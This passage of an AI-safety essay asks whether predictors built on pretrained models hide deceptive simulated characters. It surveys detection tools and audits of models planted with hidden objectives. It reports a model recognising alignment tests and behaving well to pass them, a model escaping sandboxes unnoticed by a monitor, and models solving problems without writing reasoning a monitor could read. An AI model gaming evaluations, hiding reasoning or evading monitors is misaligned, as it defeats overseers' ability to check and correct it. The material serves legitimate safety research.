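A system that can uncover a fraud from scattered documents could probably also work out its own situation. It might infer that it is an AI, that a committee acts on its answers and that its developers may replace it. One objection to non-agentic AI is that a good enough hypothesis generator will form such hypotheses and, as a result, have something to protect.

Bengio and colleagues reply that knowing a consequence is different from preferring it. As in the petrol example, the Predictor would estimate the effects of publishing each answer, perhaps a 90 per cent chance of an audit for an answer of 0.10 and 5 per cent for 0.60. Neither estimate is a reason to choose one answer over the other. In terms of the three pillars, self-knowledge adds to intelligence but not to goal-directedness.

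A predictor can likewise consider hypotheses about hostile agents without becoming one. If the evidence suggested that a hidden AI was manipulating the company, an honest predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and the guardrail would be more likely to withhold an answer. The 2025 paper also suggests, as a precaution, asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

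This reply is convincing for an exact posterior over facts about the world. It is less convincing for a network that still predicts text, because the network may imitate an AI once it infers that an AI is the author. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. An engine built from a pretrained model might likewise correctly identify itself as an AI and then answer like an AI from fiction.

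### When the disagreement matters

For the accurate engine, the disagreement is mostly about words. One person may say that the network simulates the director's goal, another that it represents the goal, and a third that it contains a goal that it doesn't act on. All three expect the network to answer 0.10 and would probably agree about its other answers too. The disagreement over whether the tilted engine's goal belongs to the engine or to a character is also partly about words, since the director escapes the audit either way.

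The disagreement matters when it leads people to expect different behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose the documents no longer mention the director, whose honest successor would welcome an audit. If the director's character caused the tilt, the tilt should disappear and might even reverse. A router would probably keep selecting the gullible accountant for any question that resembled its training examples. If the network had a goal of its own, the tilt could continue whoever appeared in the documents, or disappear until circumstances made it useful again.

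The remedies also differ. Making scheming characters rarer would help if they cause the tilt, but it would do little about a router that relies on honest but ignorant characters, or about a goal that belongs to the network itself. Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. The evidence on that question comes from assistants, and nobody appears to have tested these competing predictions on a posterior sampler.

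## How could a simulated agent be detected?

To predict the finance director's lie, even an accurate inference engine has to represent her goal. Finding a representation of a deceptive agent inside an engine is therefore poor evidence that the agent affects the engine's answers.

Suppose one engine in ten is tilted towards the director. A detector finds a representation of a liar in 95 per cent of tilted engines, but also in 90 per cent of accurate ones, because both kinds have read the same documents. After a positive result, the probability that an engine is tilted is

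0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.105,

hardly more than before. Suppose another test looks for errors that favour the director, and finds them in 80 per cent of tilted engines and 2 per cent of accurate ones. A positive result now raises the probability to 0.82. A useful test has to connect the representation to errors that favour some outcome.

Researchers can look for that connection by reading and altering the engine's internal activity, or by asking it carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers. The evidence on both approaches comes from chat models and AI agents, and nobody appears to have used either to look for characters in a posterior sampler.

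### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a personality trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. Researchers need only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure uses the description to obtain two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and the vector is the difference between their averages:

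v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

Researchers monitor a model by measuring how far its current activity h extends along the trait vector v, and steer it by replacing h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, which could counteract an unwanted trait introduced by fine-tuning without retraining the model. Researchers also extracted a vector for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, ten in all, and found that combining them arithmetically had corresponding effects on the traits. The Assistant Axis and the persona features in GPT-4o are similar directions.

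In an inference engine, a high reading on a dishonesty vector could mean that the engine is dishonest or that it is representing someone else who is. Researchers can learn more by blocking the vector's direction, but they can easily misread the result. If the accurate engine can no longer represent a liar, it may start to treat the director as honest, and its answer might rise from 0.10 to 0.40. The tilted engine would lose the same ability along with its tilt, so its answer might fall from 0.60 to 0.40. Only the tilted engine becomes more accurate, but researchers can see this only on questions where they already know the correct posterior.

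### Activation oracles

A persona vector measures one trait that researchers have chosen in advance, whereas an *activation oracle* is a language model that answers open questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study with LoRA. The oracle reads a question that contains placeholder tokens, and software adds the studied model's recorded activity to the oracle's own activity at those tokens.

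Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a hidden instruction, such as one to act like a pirate, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the recorded activity. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 GPU hours.

They then tried the oracles on models with secrets. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. When Llama 3.3 70B secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. Methods that used no internal activity were still competitive. The best of them had the model write the user's next message, starting from words such as "The secret is", and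 the oracles matched or beat it on only two of three tasks.

All these oracles started from a model without the secret. In August 2026, *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, by Raffaello Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, tested oracles without that advantage. (This is not the Fornasiere who co-wrote *The Scientist AI*.) The team used versions of OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model, with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They built one oracle from each kind and a third from an ordinary version. The table shows approximate detection rates from MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model*, which took them from the study's charts.

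| Oracle built from | Detects the Italian-food preference | Detects the submarine fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 65% | 69% |
| Italian-food model | 19% | 70% |
| Submarine model | 57% | 3% |

Each oracle failed to detect the trait of the model it was built from. In this version of the test, the oracles read the difference in activity between the audited model and their own starting model, which might remove most of the evidence of a trait the two models shared. But the same pattern appeared with unsubtracted activity, although no oracle then detected more than about 23 per cent. It also appeared in the models with secret words, where an oracle built from ordinary Gemma recovered 38.8 per cent of the words when the prompts asked for hints, and oracles built from the models with secret words recovered 21.6 per cent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports a similar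 failure, even though the hidden word was still present in the activity.

Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is present in every training example but never mentioned in the training answers. They studied the worst case, in which the starting model fully expressed the trait.

Simulated agents are hard to detect in an engine built from a pretrained model, because its characters date from pretraining and there is no earlier language model without them to compare it with. An oracle built from the base model could probably report what fine-tuning had added, but might overlook a slant already in the base model. The oracle may do better with a character that appears only after certain prompts, since its training includes questions about temporary personas, such as a pirate.

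Other tests are also discouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the recorded activity. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, the released oracles for Qwen3 performed at or barely above chance. In one of these tasks, a model had changed its answer to suit the user, then justified it with reasoning that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning. A tilted engine would present much the same problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data makes oracles modestly less vague and less likely to make things up.

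### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's internal activity without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two models together. A verbaliser turns recorded activity into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activity from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for closer reconstructions, so nobody has to label what the activity means. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activity.

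An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

Researchers can also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit and carrots. Replacing these with a mouse and cheese changed the rhyme about half the time. The same method might work on an inference engine. If a description included the claim that the director must avoid an audit, researchers could delete that claim and see whether the probability moved towards the correct posterior.

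The descriptions often contain false details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right. More training may not fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activity, and that the text can still describe the activity wrongly.

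*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well true descriptions can be distinguished from false ones, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a description that differed in one false claim, it scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than chance. "The model expects the director to deceive the auditor" and "the model is helping the director to deceive the auditor" also differ in one claim. They are probably even harder to tell apart, because the paper tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, and these are about what the model is doing.

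Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Its interpretability team says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Lindsey also considers such monitoring increasingly urgent because models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning.

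### Audits of models with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams investigate a model trained to have a hidden objective. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, success depended on access to the model and its training data. One team could read the training data and sample freely from the model, but could not use sparse autoencoder features. It uncovered the objective by starting the model's reply with an unfinished private note about what not to mention. A team with only ordinary API access failed.

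A later comparison of eight techniques found that searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best. Having the model play a character who knows what the assistant knows but doesn't want to hide it was also promising. An inference engine's developers could try this with the underlying network, but an outside auditor who can only submit statements and read probabilities could not, and would have even less access than the team that failed.

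Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same misaligned model to AI agents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder were better at finding the root cause of the misalignment than those without one, and could find it without seeing the training data.

A planted trait may be a poor substitute for one that a model picked up by itself. MINT Research describes a study that planted traits in 54 small models using seven training methods, and found that how well interpretability tools worked depended strongly on the training method. A detection rate from one planted objective is therefore weak evidence about how detectable a character would be if a network had learned it from millions of novels and web pages.

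### Checking probabilities against one another

Probabilities have to obey rules that ordinary conversation does not. Two paraphrases of a statement should get the same probability, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. If the tilted engine gives 0.60 to "the accounts are complete" and 0.85 to "the accounts leave something out", the total is 1.45, so at least one answer is wrong.

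Another check splits the question into parts. Suppose the engine gives a probability of 0.9 that the company's bank will confirm a loan missing from the accounts. It gives a probability of 0.02 that the accounts are complete if the bank confirms the loan, and 0.80 if it doesn't. Together these imply

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098,

but the engine's direct answer was 0.60. The tilt affected the question that the committee asked and left the others alone.

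An engine could pass this check by changing its other answers to match. To support 0.60, it could lower the probability of the loan from 0.9 to about 0.26. But across many companies, banks would then confirm loans far more often than the engine predicted. Consistency checks are therefore most useful when they connect a question nobody can verify to questions that will soon have known answers.

However, an inconsistency shows that a network has made an error, but not why. Even a network with no simulated agent can mishandle a negation, so researchers still have to find out whether the errors favour anyone's interests.

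### Facts, claims and beneficiaries

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a fact and a record of someone claiming it. This suggests asking the engine how likely the accounts are to be complete, and how likely the director is to say that they are. The accurate engine gives 0.10 and 0.95. An engine that still predicts text would tend to give similar answers to both questions. Testers should choose false statements that people often repeat and true ones that people seldom mention, since these separate the two kinds of engine most clearly.

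Testers can also add the director's claim to the evidence. Suppose directors say that their accounts are complete 99 per cent of the time when they are and 95 per cent of the time when they aren't. The claim then multiplies the odds that the accounts are complete by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, which should raise the engine's answer from 0.10 to only 0.104. If the answer jumps to 0.40, the engine is giving the claim far too much weight. It might do the same with anyone's claim, so this pair does not show that it favours the director.

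A better test of favouritism changes only who benefits, but who benefits can itself be evidence about whether the accounts are reliable. A director with shares to sell has more reason to hide a loss, so an honest engine may well give her accounts less weight. The benefit should therefore depend on something unrelated to the accounts. Suppose that, after the books have closed, a lottery gives a block of the company's shares to either the director or a stranger, and the winner will sell them before any audit could finish. Nobody knew about the lottery when preparing the accounts. All the other documents stay the same, so the correct answer is 0.10 in both versions.

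| Engine | Director wins the shares | Stranger wins the shares | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fixed tilt | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Responsive tilt | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.60 |

The pair reveals the responsive tilt but not the fixed one, which the bank question would detect. Real differences would be smaller and noisier. Suppose the differences across 100 such pairs about different companies average 0.30 in log odds, enough to move an answer from 0.10 to 0.13, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√100 = 0.10, so the average is three standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a tilt of 0.10 equally clearly would take 900 pairs, which requires little compute for an engine that answers with a single number.

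As with measures of goal-directedness, the test can detect favouritism only towards the beneficiaries that testers think to vary. An engine that favoured its own developers or other AI systems would pass if all the questions were about directors.

### Tests that the engine can recognise

These comparisons assume that an engine answers test questions as it would real ones. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. After researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

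A model's suspicion that it is being tested may be detectable even if the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders' descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

An engine without memory has only the query as context, so realistic tests are easier to write for it than for an AI agent, whose whole working environment testers must fake. But a lottery for shares looks like an invented puzzle. Testers could instead change one name or owner in real queries, or repeat the test with the evaluation-awareness direction suppressed.

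Written reasoning is another source of evidence that is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how readily monitors can catch a particular system. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) warns that several properties it depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

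The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

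AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

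These were general-purpose models, not inference engines, but a Predictor that returns one number writes no reasoning either. If a network can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, it can probably work out who gains from its answer the same way. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down. A developer who builds an inference engine on the best available base model may therefore be using the one that is hardest to check. An Explainer writes down its hypotheses, but they may leave out whatever led it to choose them.

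### A proposal: plant a character and look for it

No published experiment combines these methods on an inference engine. The following design is a proposal.

Researchers would invent Marlow, a shipping adviser who overstates the probability of anything that helps the fictional port of Halden. They would train copies of one base model on different texts about Marlow, then fine-tune every copy to be a posterior sampler, using the same questions, whose correct answers an ordinary program can calculate. During fine-tuning, they would also train one group of copies on Marlow's answers about Halden, to make sure that some engines are biased in Halden's favor.

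| What the copies learn | Represent Marlow? | Errors favour Halden? | Effect of blocking Marlow's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Marlow | No | No | None |
| Other people's descriptions of Marlow | Yes | No | Worse predictions of what Marlow will say |
| Marlow's own advice | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marlow's own advice, then Marlow's answers about Halden | Yes | Yes | Smaller errors about Halden |

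Auditors would not know which copy belonged to which group. They would use paired questions to look for errors, with a random draw deciding whether Halden or another port benefits. They would then search for a direction linked to those errors, block it and check whether the answers moved closer to the calculated posteriors.

The copies trained only on descriptions of Marlow are the most important control. If a method flags 18 of the 20 tilted copies but also 16 of these 20 controls, it detects knowledge of Marlow and cannot be used to test for steering. It is worth using if it flags 18 tilted copies and only 1 control. The copies trained on Marlow's own advice would show whether a character learned before the fine-tuning can tilt an engine that nobody trained to favour Halden.

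The researchers should use several training methods to plant Marlow, because the study of 54 models found that the method matters a lot. They should also build two activation oracles, one from the untouched base model and one from a copy that already contains Marlow, to measure the blind spot directly.

Marlow would probably still be easier to find than a character from ordinary pretraining, who has no single name or known favourite port. To make the search more realistic, the researchers could tell the auditors that some copies might favour someone, without saying whom.

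## Does the formal safety argument hold for a predictor that starts from a pretrained model?

Tests can miss a character that nobody thought to look for, so it would help to know that training seldom produces a dangerous engine. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue this mathematically for a Predictor that starts from random weights. In its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Unlike most of the evidence on characters, it is about an inference engine, but it is theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured the quantities in it.

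### The theorem

Designers choose a harmful event, such as severe psychological harm to many users of a chatbot. They then compare the risk of that event when the Predictor answers queries behind its guardrail with the risk when the system never answers. A *dangerous predictor* is one whose answers raise the log odds of the event by more than a chosen threshold. If the risk without answers is 0.001, a predictor that raises it to 0.002 increases the log odds by 0.69, and one that raises it to 0.005 increases them by 1.61. With a threshold of 1, only the second predictor is dangerous. Both risks come from the exact posterior, so a harm that the data gave no reason to expect does not count.

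The training loss is zero only for a predictor that matches the exact posterior on every query. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible losses into *loss bands* of equal width. Predictors in the same band are about equally wrong overall but make different mistakes.

The *initial dangerous fraction*, R, is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. The *enrichment factor*, C, is an upper bound on how much training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. Under the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every training step. The shares in this invented example are in predictors per million.

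| Loss | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Trained predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 5% |

Here R is 4 per million and C is 5 (from the middle band), so the bound is 20 per million. The actual probability is 0.70 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 4.8 per million.

The proof is the same calculation in general form. Let p₀ describe the predictors before training and pₜ those after t steps. Then

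pₜ(danger) = Σ pₜ(danger | B) · pₜ(B) ≤ Σ C · p₀(danger | B) · pₜ(B) ≤ C · R · Σ pₜ(B) = C · R,

where each sum runs over all the bands B. The last step works because the shares of trained predictors in the bands add up to one. The algebra is easy, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small.

The argument also depends on comparing predictors with similar losses. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that randomly drawn starting weights would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. Training reaches such networks anyway because it keeps lowering the loss. Showing that dangerous predictors are rare among all random networks would therefore prove little. They have to be rare among networks with the same loss, because the loss itself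 doesn't favor any of those networks over the others.

That makes R hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but they acknowledge that a search can't confirm it. Nearly all random networks also have a high loss, so sampling them reveals almost nothing about the low-loss bands. Scherlis and Belrose can estimate the volume of similar networks around a trained one, but the simplest version of their method usually underestimates this volume by millions of orders of magnitude.

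### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues base their argument for a small C on *consequence-invariant training*, which treats equally probable futures alike even if the network does not. If a shuffle σ of those futures turns predictor Q into σQ and Q′ into σQ′, training must be as likely to change σQ into σQ′ as Q into Q′.

In practice, developers must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or because of what someone expects them to cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions, and also saving twenty versions of the Predictor, trying them all for a month and keeping the one with the most accurate forecasts. As in the petrol example, that could select a version that causes shortages. Developers must choose between versions using the fixed dataset. They can add what happened after deployment to the data for a later training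 run.

The Predictor can still learn about consequences, as the guardrail requires. Training penalises it for wrongly predicting whether an answer would cause a shortage, but not for causing one. One suggested design splits the loss into two parts. The first trains the Predictor's beliefs about how the world works, using past data. The second trains it to predict the future from those beliefs, without sending any training signal back to change them. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this design meets their formal definition.

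Fornasiere and colleagues describe the approach as a path from a random network, which has no coherent goals, to an ideal scientist, who has no preference about outcomes. The remaining danger is that the network acquires goals along the way. A pretrained network might already have some at the start.

### A bound with four terms

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a more detailed bound. In any loss band, the share of dangerous predictors after t steps is at most

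exp( feature localization + initialization distortion + log N − dΨ ).

The last term, dΨ, is the *within-band sparsity*, which measures how rare coordinated errors are. The number d is roughly how many queries the Predictor can answer, and Ψ is the sparsity per query. In the simplest model, a predictor's error has a fixed total size and points in a random direction in d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions contain a fraction m/d of the squared error. If d is a million, m is 10,000 and the harm requires 2 per cent of the squared error instead of the average 1 per cent, then dΨ is about 1,957 and the chance of such an error is at most about one in 10⁸⁵⁰. Bengio and colleagues warn that these errors can become far less rare if they lie along directions in which a network can change a great deal without changing its loss.

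N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm. A million patterns would add only 13.8 to the exponent, so having many possible harmful characters does not by itself weaken the bound much.

*Feature localization* measures how much training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. The optimizer responds to features such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, and one of these might be linked to danger. If that link made a dangerous predictor a thousand times as likely, the term would be the natural log of 1,000, about 6.9. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether such features can identify a stand-in for the dangerous set among predictors with similar losses.

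Some indirect evidence suggests that this term could be small. If training produced networks with equal loss in proportion to how common they were at the start, there would be no enrichment and C would be 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably not strictly true, but their results are consistent with a looser version. They studied ordinary neural networks, including language models, and did not test for dangerous behaviour.

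A pretrained start changes the *initialization distortion* term most directly. The sparsity estimate assumes a neutral spread of predictors within each band, but real starting networks need not be spread that way. The distortion is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the harmful patterns are among real starting networks as in the neutral spread. It is zero if the patterns are equally likely in both, and 4.6 if they are a hundred times as likely among the real networks.

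Bengio and colleagues point out that a cautious random initialization can help. A network whose log odds begin near zero gives every harm a probability near 0.5. A harmful action would pass a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 only if the network's log odds of harm were below −2.94. If the initial log odds are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens for about one answer in 500 million. The benefit probably fades as training lowers the loss, because most possible harms are unlikely and an accurate predictor must give them low probabilities.

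A pretrained model would not start with this caution. It has learned that most conversations harm nobody, so it may assign a low probability to harm even in the few that cause it. This alone might add only a little to the distortion, since the errors could still be unrelated. A much larger distortion would require something that makes the errors occur together.

### Ten thousand errors

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the sparsity argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming healthy users might require the Predictor to underestimate the risk in 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. Suppose 1 per cent of the predictors in a loss band would make any particular error. If the errors are independent, the share that would make all of them is

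0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. R is the actual share of dangerous predictors, however their errors arise, and the calculation only illustrates why R might be tiny. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much independence matters for safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1, they all fail one time in ten billion when independent, but one time in ten when perfectly correlated.

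The same weights produce all of a Predictor's answers, so we can't simply assume that its mistakes are independent. For a random network, independence is at least a reasonable starting assumption, because the weights were not selected to connect a mistake about one user with a mistake about another.

### One character behind all the errors

Bengio and colleagues exclude predictors that start from a pretrained model. The analysis below considers how such a start would affect their bound, and is not a result from their paper or from an experiment.

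Suppose the Predictor inherits the character of a self-help guru who believes that distress is a sign of progress. If the guru's opinions determined the Predictor's estimates of harm, it would underestimate the risk in conversation after conversation, and all 10,000 errors would have the same cause.

Almost any large language model could probably write in the guru's voice, but that isn't enough to make a predictor dangerous. What matters is the share of starting models in which the guru would control the answers about harm. Suppose it is 0.0001 of those in a given loss band. The neutral spread gives a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the distortion has to be at least

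log( 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ) = 19,996 × 2.303 ≈ 46,000.

The table adds up the terms for a single harmful pattern, assuming that training accidentally makes dangerous predictors a thousand times as common.

| Term | Random start | Pretrained start with the guru |
|---|---|---|
| Within-band sparsity | −46,051.7 | −46,051.7 |
| Initialization distortion | 0 | 46,042.5 |
| Feature localization | 6.9 | 6.9 |
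| Total | −46,044.8 | −2.3 |
| Bound on the dangerous share | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁷ | 0.10 |

A thousandfold enrichment makes no practical difference with a random start, but with the guru it raises the bound to 10 per cent, and a ten-thousandfold enrichment would make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues expect feature localization to grow roughly with the number of errors that must be coordinated, which is 10,000 here. This growth is harmless if the sparsity term remains much larger, as they expect for a random start. With the guru, the distortion of 46,000 leaves only 9.2 of the sparsity term to offset feature localization.

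This enrichment may be easier to produce than it sounds. In chat models, fine-tuning on a narrow task has made a broad character much more common, and blocking a few internal directions stopped the change. If a single direction controls the guru, an update that happens to move the network along it could produce thousands of related errors at once.

Measuring the rate of individual errors would not reveal the guru either. If 99.99% of the starting models make each error 1% of the time, and the rest always make it, the overall rate is 1.01% instead of 1.00%. Testers would have to check whether the same models keep making errors that contribute to the same harmful outcome.

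A real harm would seldom require all 10,000 errors. This weakens a possible defense of the theorem, that even a guru isn't wrong every time. A character who makes each error with an independent probability of 0.9 would make all 10,000 only once in about 10⁴⁵⁸ attempts, but if 8,000 were enough to cause the harm, the character would almost always succeed.

Counting pretraining as part of training wouldn't avoid the distortion. The starting weights would then be random again, but the guru's share would have to appear in the feature localization term instead, raising it by about 46,000. Excluding rewards for consequences wouldn't prevent this, because the characters come from pretraining on a fixed collection of text, which contains no such reward.

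The distortion from the guru, about 46,000 in natural-log units, is also small compared with the information pretraining puts into a network. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the rarity of a trained network as a measure of its information content. Their figure for Pythia 31M is about 830 million in the same units, some 18,000 times the distortion. The comparison is rough because their estimate isn't restricted to networks with the same loss, but it suggests that we can't dismiss a term of 46,000 as too large for ordinary pretraining to produce.

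### Starting from a single checkpoint

The theorem also assumes that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. Random weights drawn from a bell curve satisfy this assumption because every region of possible weights has some probability. But developers usually fine-tune one fixed set of pretrained weights, called a checkpoint, so a single predictor has all the initial probability. Training that changes any of its answers violates the assumption, because it produces a predictor that had zero probability at the start.

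The initial dangerous fraction also stops being informative. It is defined only for the band containing the checkpoint, where it is either 0 or 1. Starting several LoRA runs with different random seeds doesn't solve this, because LoRA's initial adjustment normally has no effect, so every run starts with the same answers.

Adding random noise to the checkpoint's weights could formally satisfy the assumption. But if the noise is small, most of the copies will have the same characters as the original, with roughly the same influence, and the theorem would then give little reason to expect a small R. Pretraining many models from different random weights would give a more meaningful distribution, but it would be very expensive. Even if developers trained twenty models and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous models could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.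 If all twenty were trained on the same text, they might also share a problem the testers had missed.

The theorem as it stands therefore gives little assurance about a predictor built from a pretrained model. A dangerous predictor might still be unlikely, but the reason would have to be something other than its rarity at the start.

### Would training remove the character?

Sustained errors should raise the loss whatever weights the network started from. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about the harm, including those the guardrail will use. A guru that keeps underestimating harm would then have a higher loss than an otherwise identical honest predictor, so further training should reduce the guru's influence. If causing the harm requires errors that add at least a certain amount to the loss, no predictor whose loss is below that amount can cause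 it.

The difference may be hard to detect. Suppose the correct risk is 0.05 and the guru gives 0.01. This adds about 0.041 to the log loss on that question. If questions about harm have 1 per cent of the training weight and the guru distorts all of them, the average loss rises by 0.0004. If the guru distorts only one in a hundred, it rises by 0.000004. Training would have to run long enough to correct an error that small, and developers could rely on the measured loss only if they could measure it that precisely.

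This reply assumes that the training questions cover the situations in which the character misleads, and that the loss measures distance from the posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior for open-ended questions, so a practical loss has to depend partly on whether the Predictor's answers agree with one another and with the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that a misleading account would conflict with paraphrases, implications and other related statements. This is plausible, but a character with a consistent but mistaken view of human psychology might produce few contradictions.

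Training can also miss hypotheses. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with poor eyesight and only an altimeter, which gives the height of the places one has visited. If an Explainer never suggests that the chatbot is wearing its users down, training may never correct the Predictor's low probability for that hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have already put forward, which would help with known kinds of harm.

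The other reply is a *limit result*. As training continues, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and the guarded system should approach the one that the posterior would control. In symbols,

limit of risk(Qₜ) = risk(posterior) ≤ safety threshold,

where Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps and risk means the increase in log odds that defines a dangerous predictor. Neither R nor C appears in this result, and nor do the starting weights. A character present at the start does no lasting damage if training eventually removes its influence. Bengio and colleagues offer the limit result as a fallback for readers who doubt that enrichment is limited.

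One of the formal safety argument's two assumptions is that the exact posterior would itself keep the total increase in risk below the threshold over the whole deployment. Small increases can still add up, but this difficulty is the same whether the predictor starts from a random initialization or a pretrained model.

The other assumption is that the Predictor reaches the posterior, which could depend on where it starts. Although the loss has a single ideal solution, a real optimizer might not find it, and with LoRA the network might not be able to represent it. The accuracy argument also assumes convergence across the questions that users are likely to ask, so errors could remain on an ever smaller set of rare ones. A character that misled the guardrail only in unusual conversations might therefore persist the longest.

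Developers also have to stop training at some point, and the limit result doesn't establish when it is safe to stop. The theorem was supposed to address this by covering every training step. Developers who start from a pretrained model would need evidence about the particular predictor they have when they stop.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model with their objective and relabelled data could provide evidence that their framework has advantages in safety and accuracy. Researchers could test for the distortion on small problems whose posteriors can be calculated. They would train many predictors from random weights and many from pretrained weights until all had the same loss, then compare how often errors that favour the same harmful outcome occur together in each group. A much higher rate in the pretrained group would be evidence of the distortion.

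## Would training from scratch on relabelled text avoid the problem?

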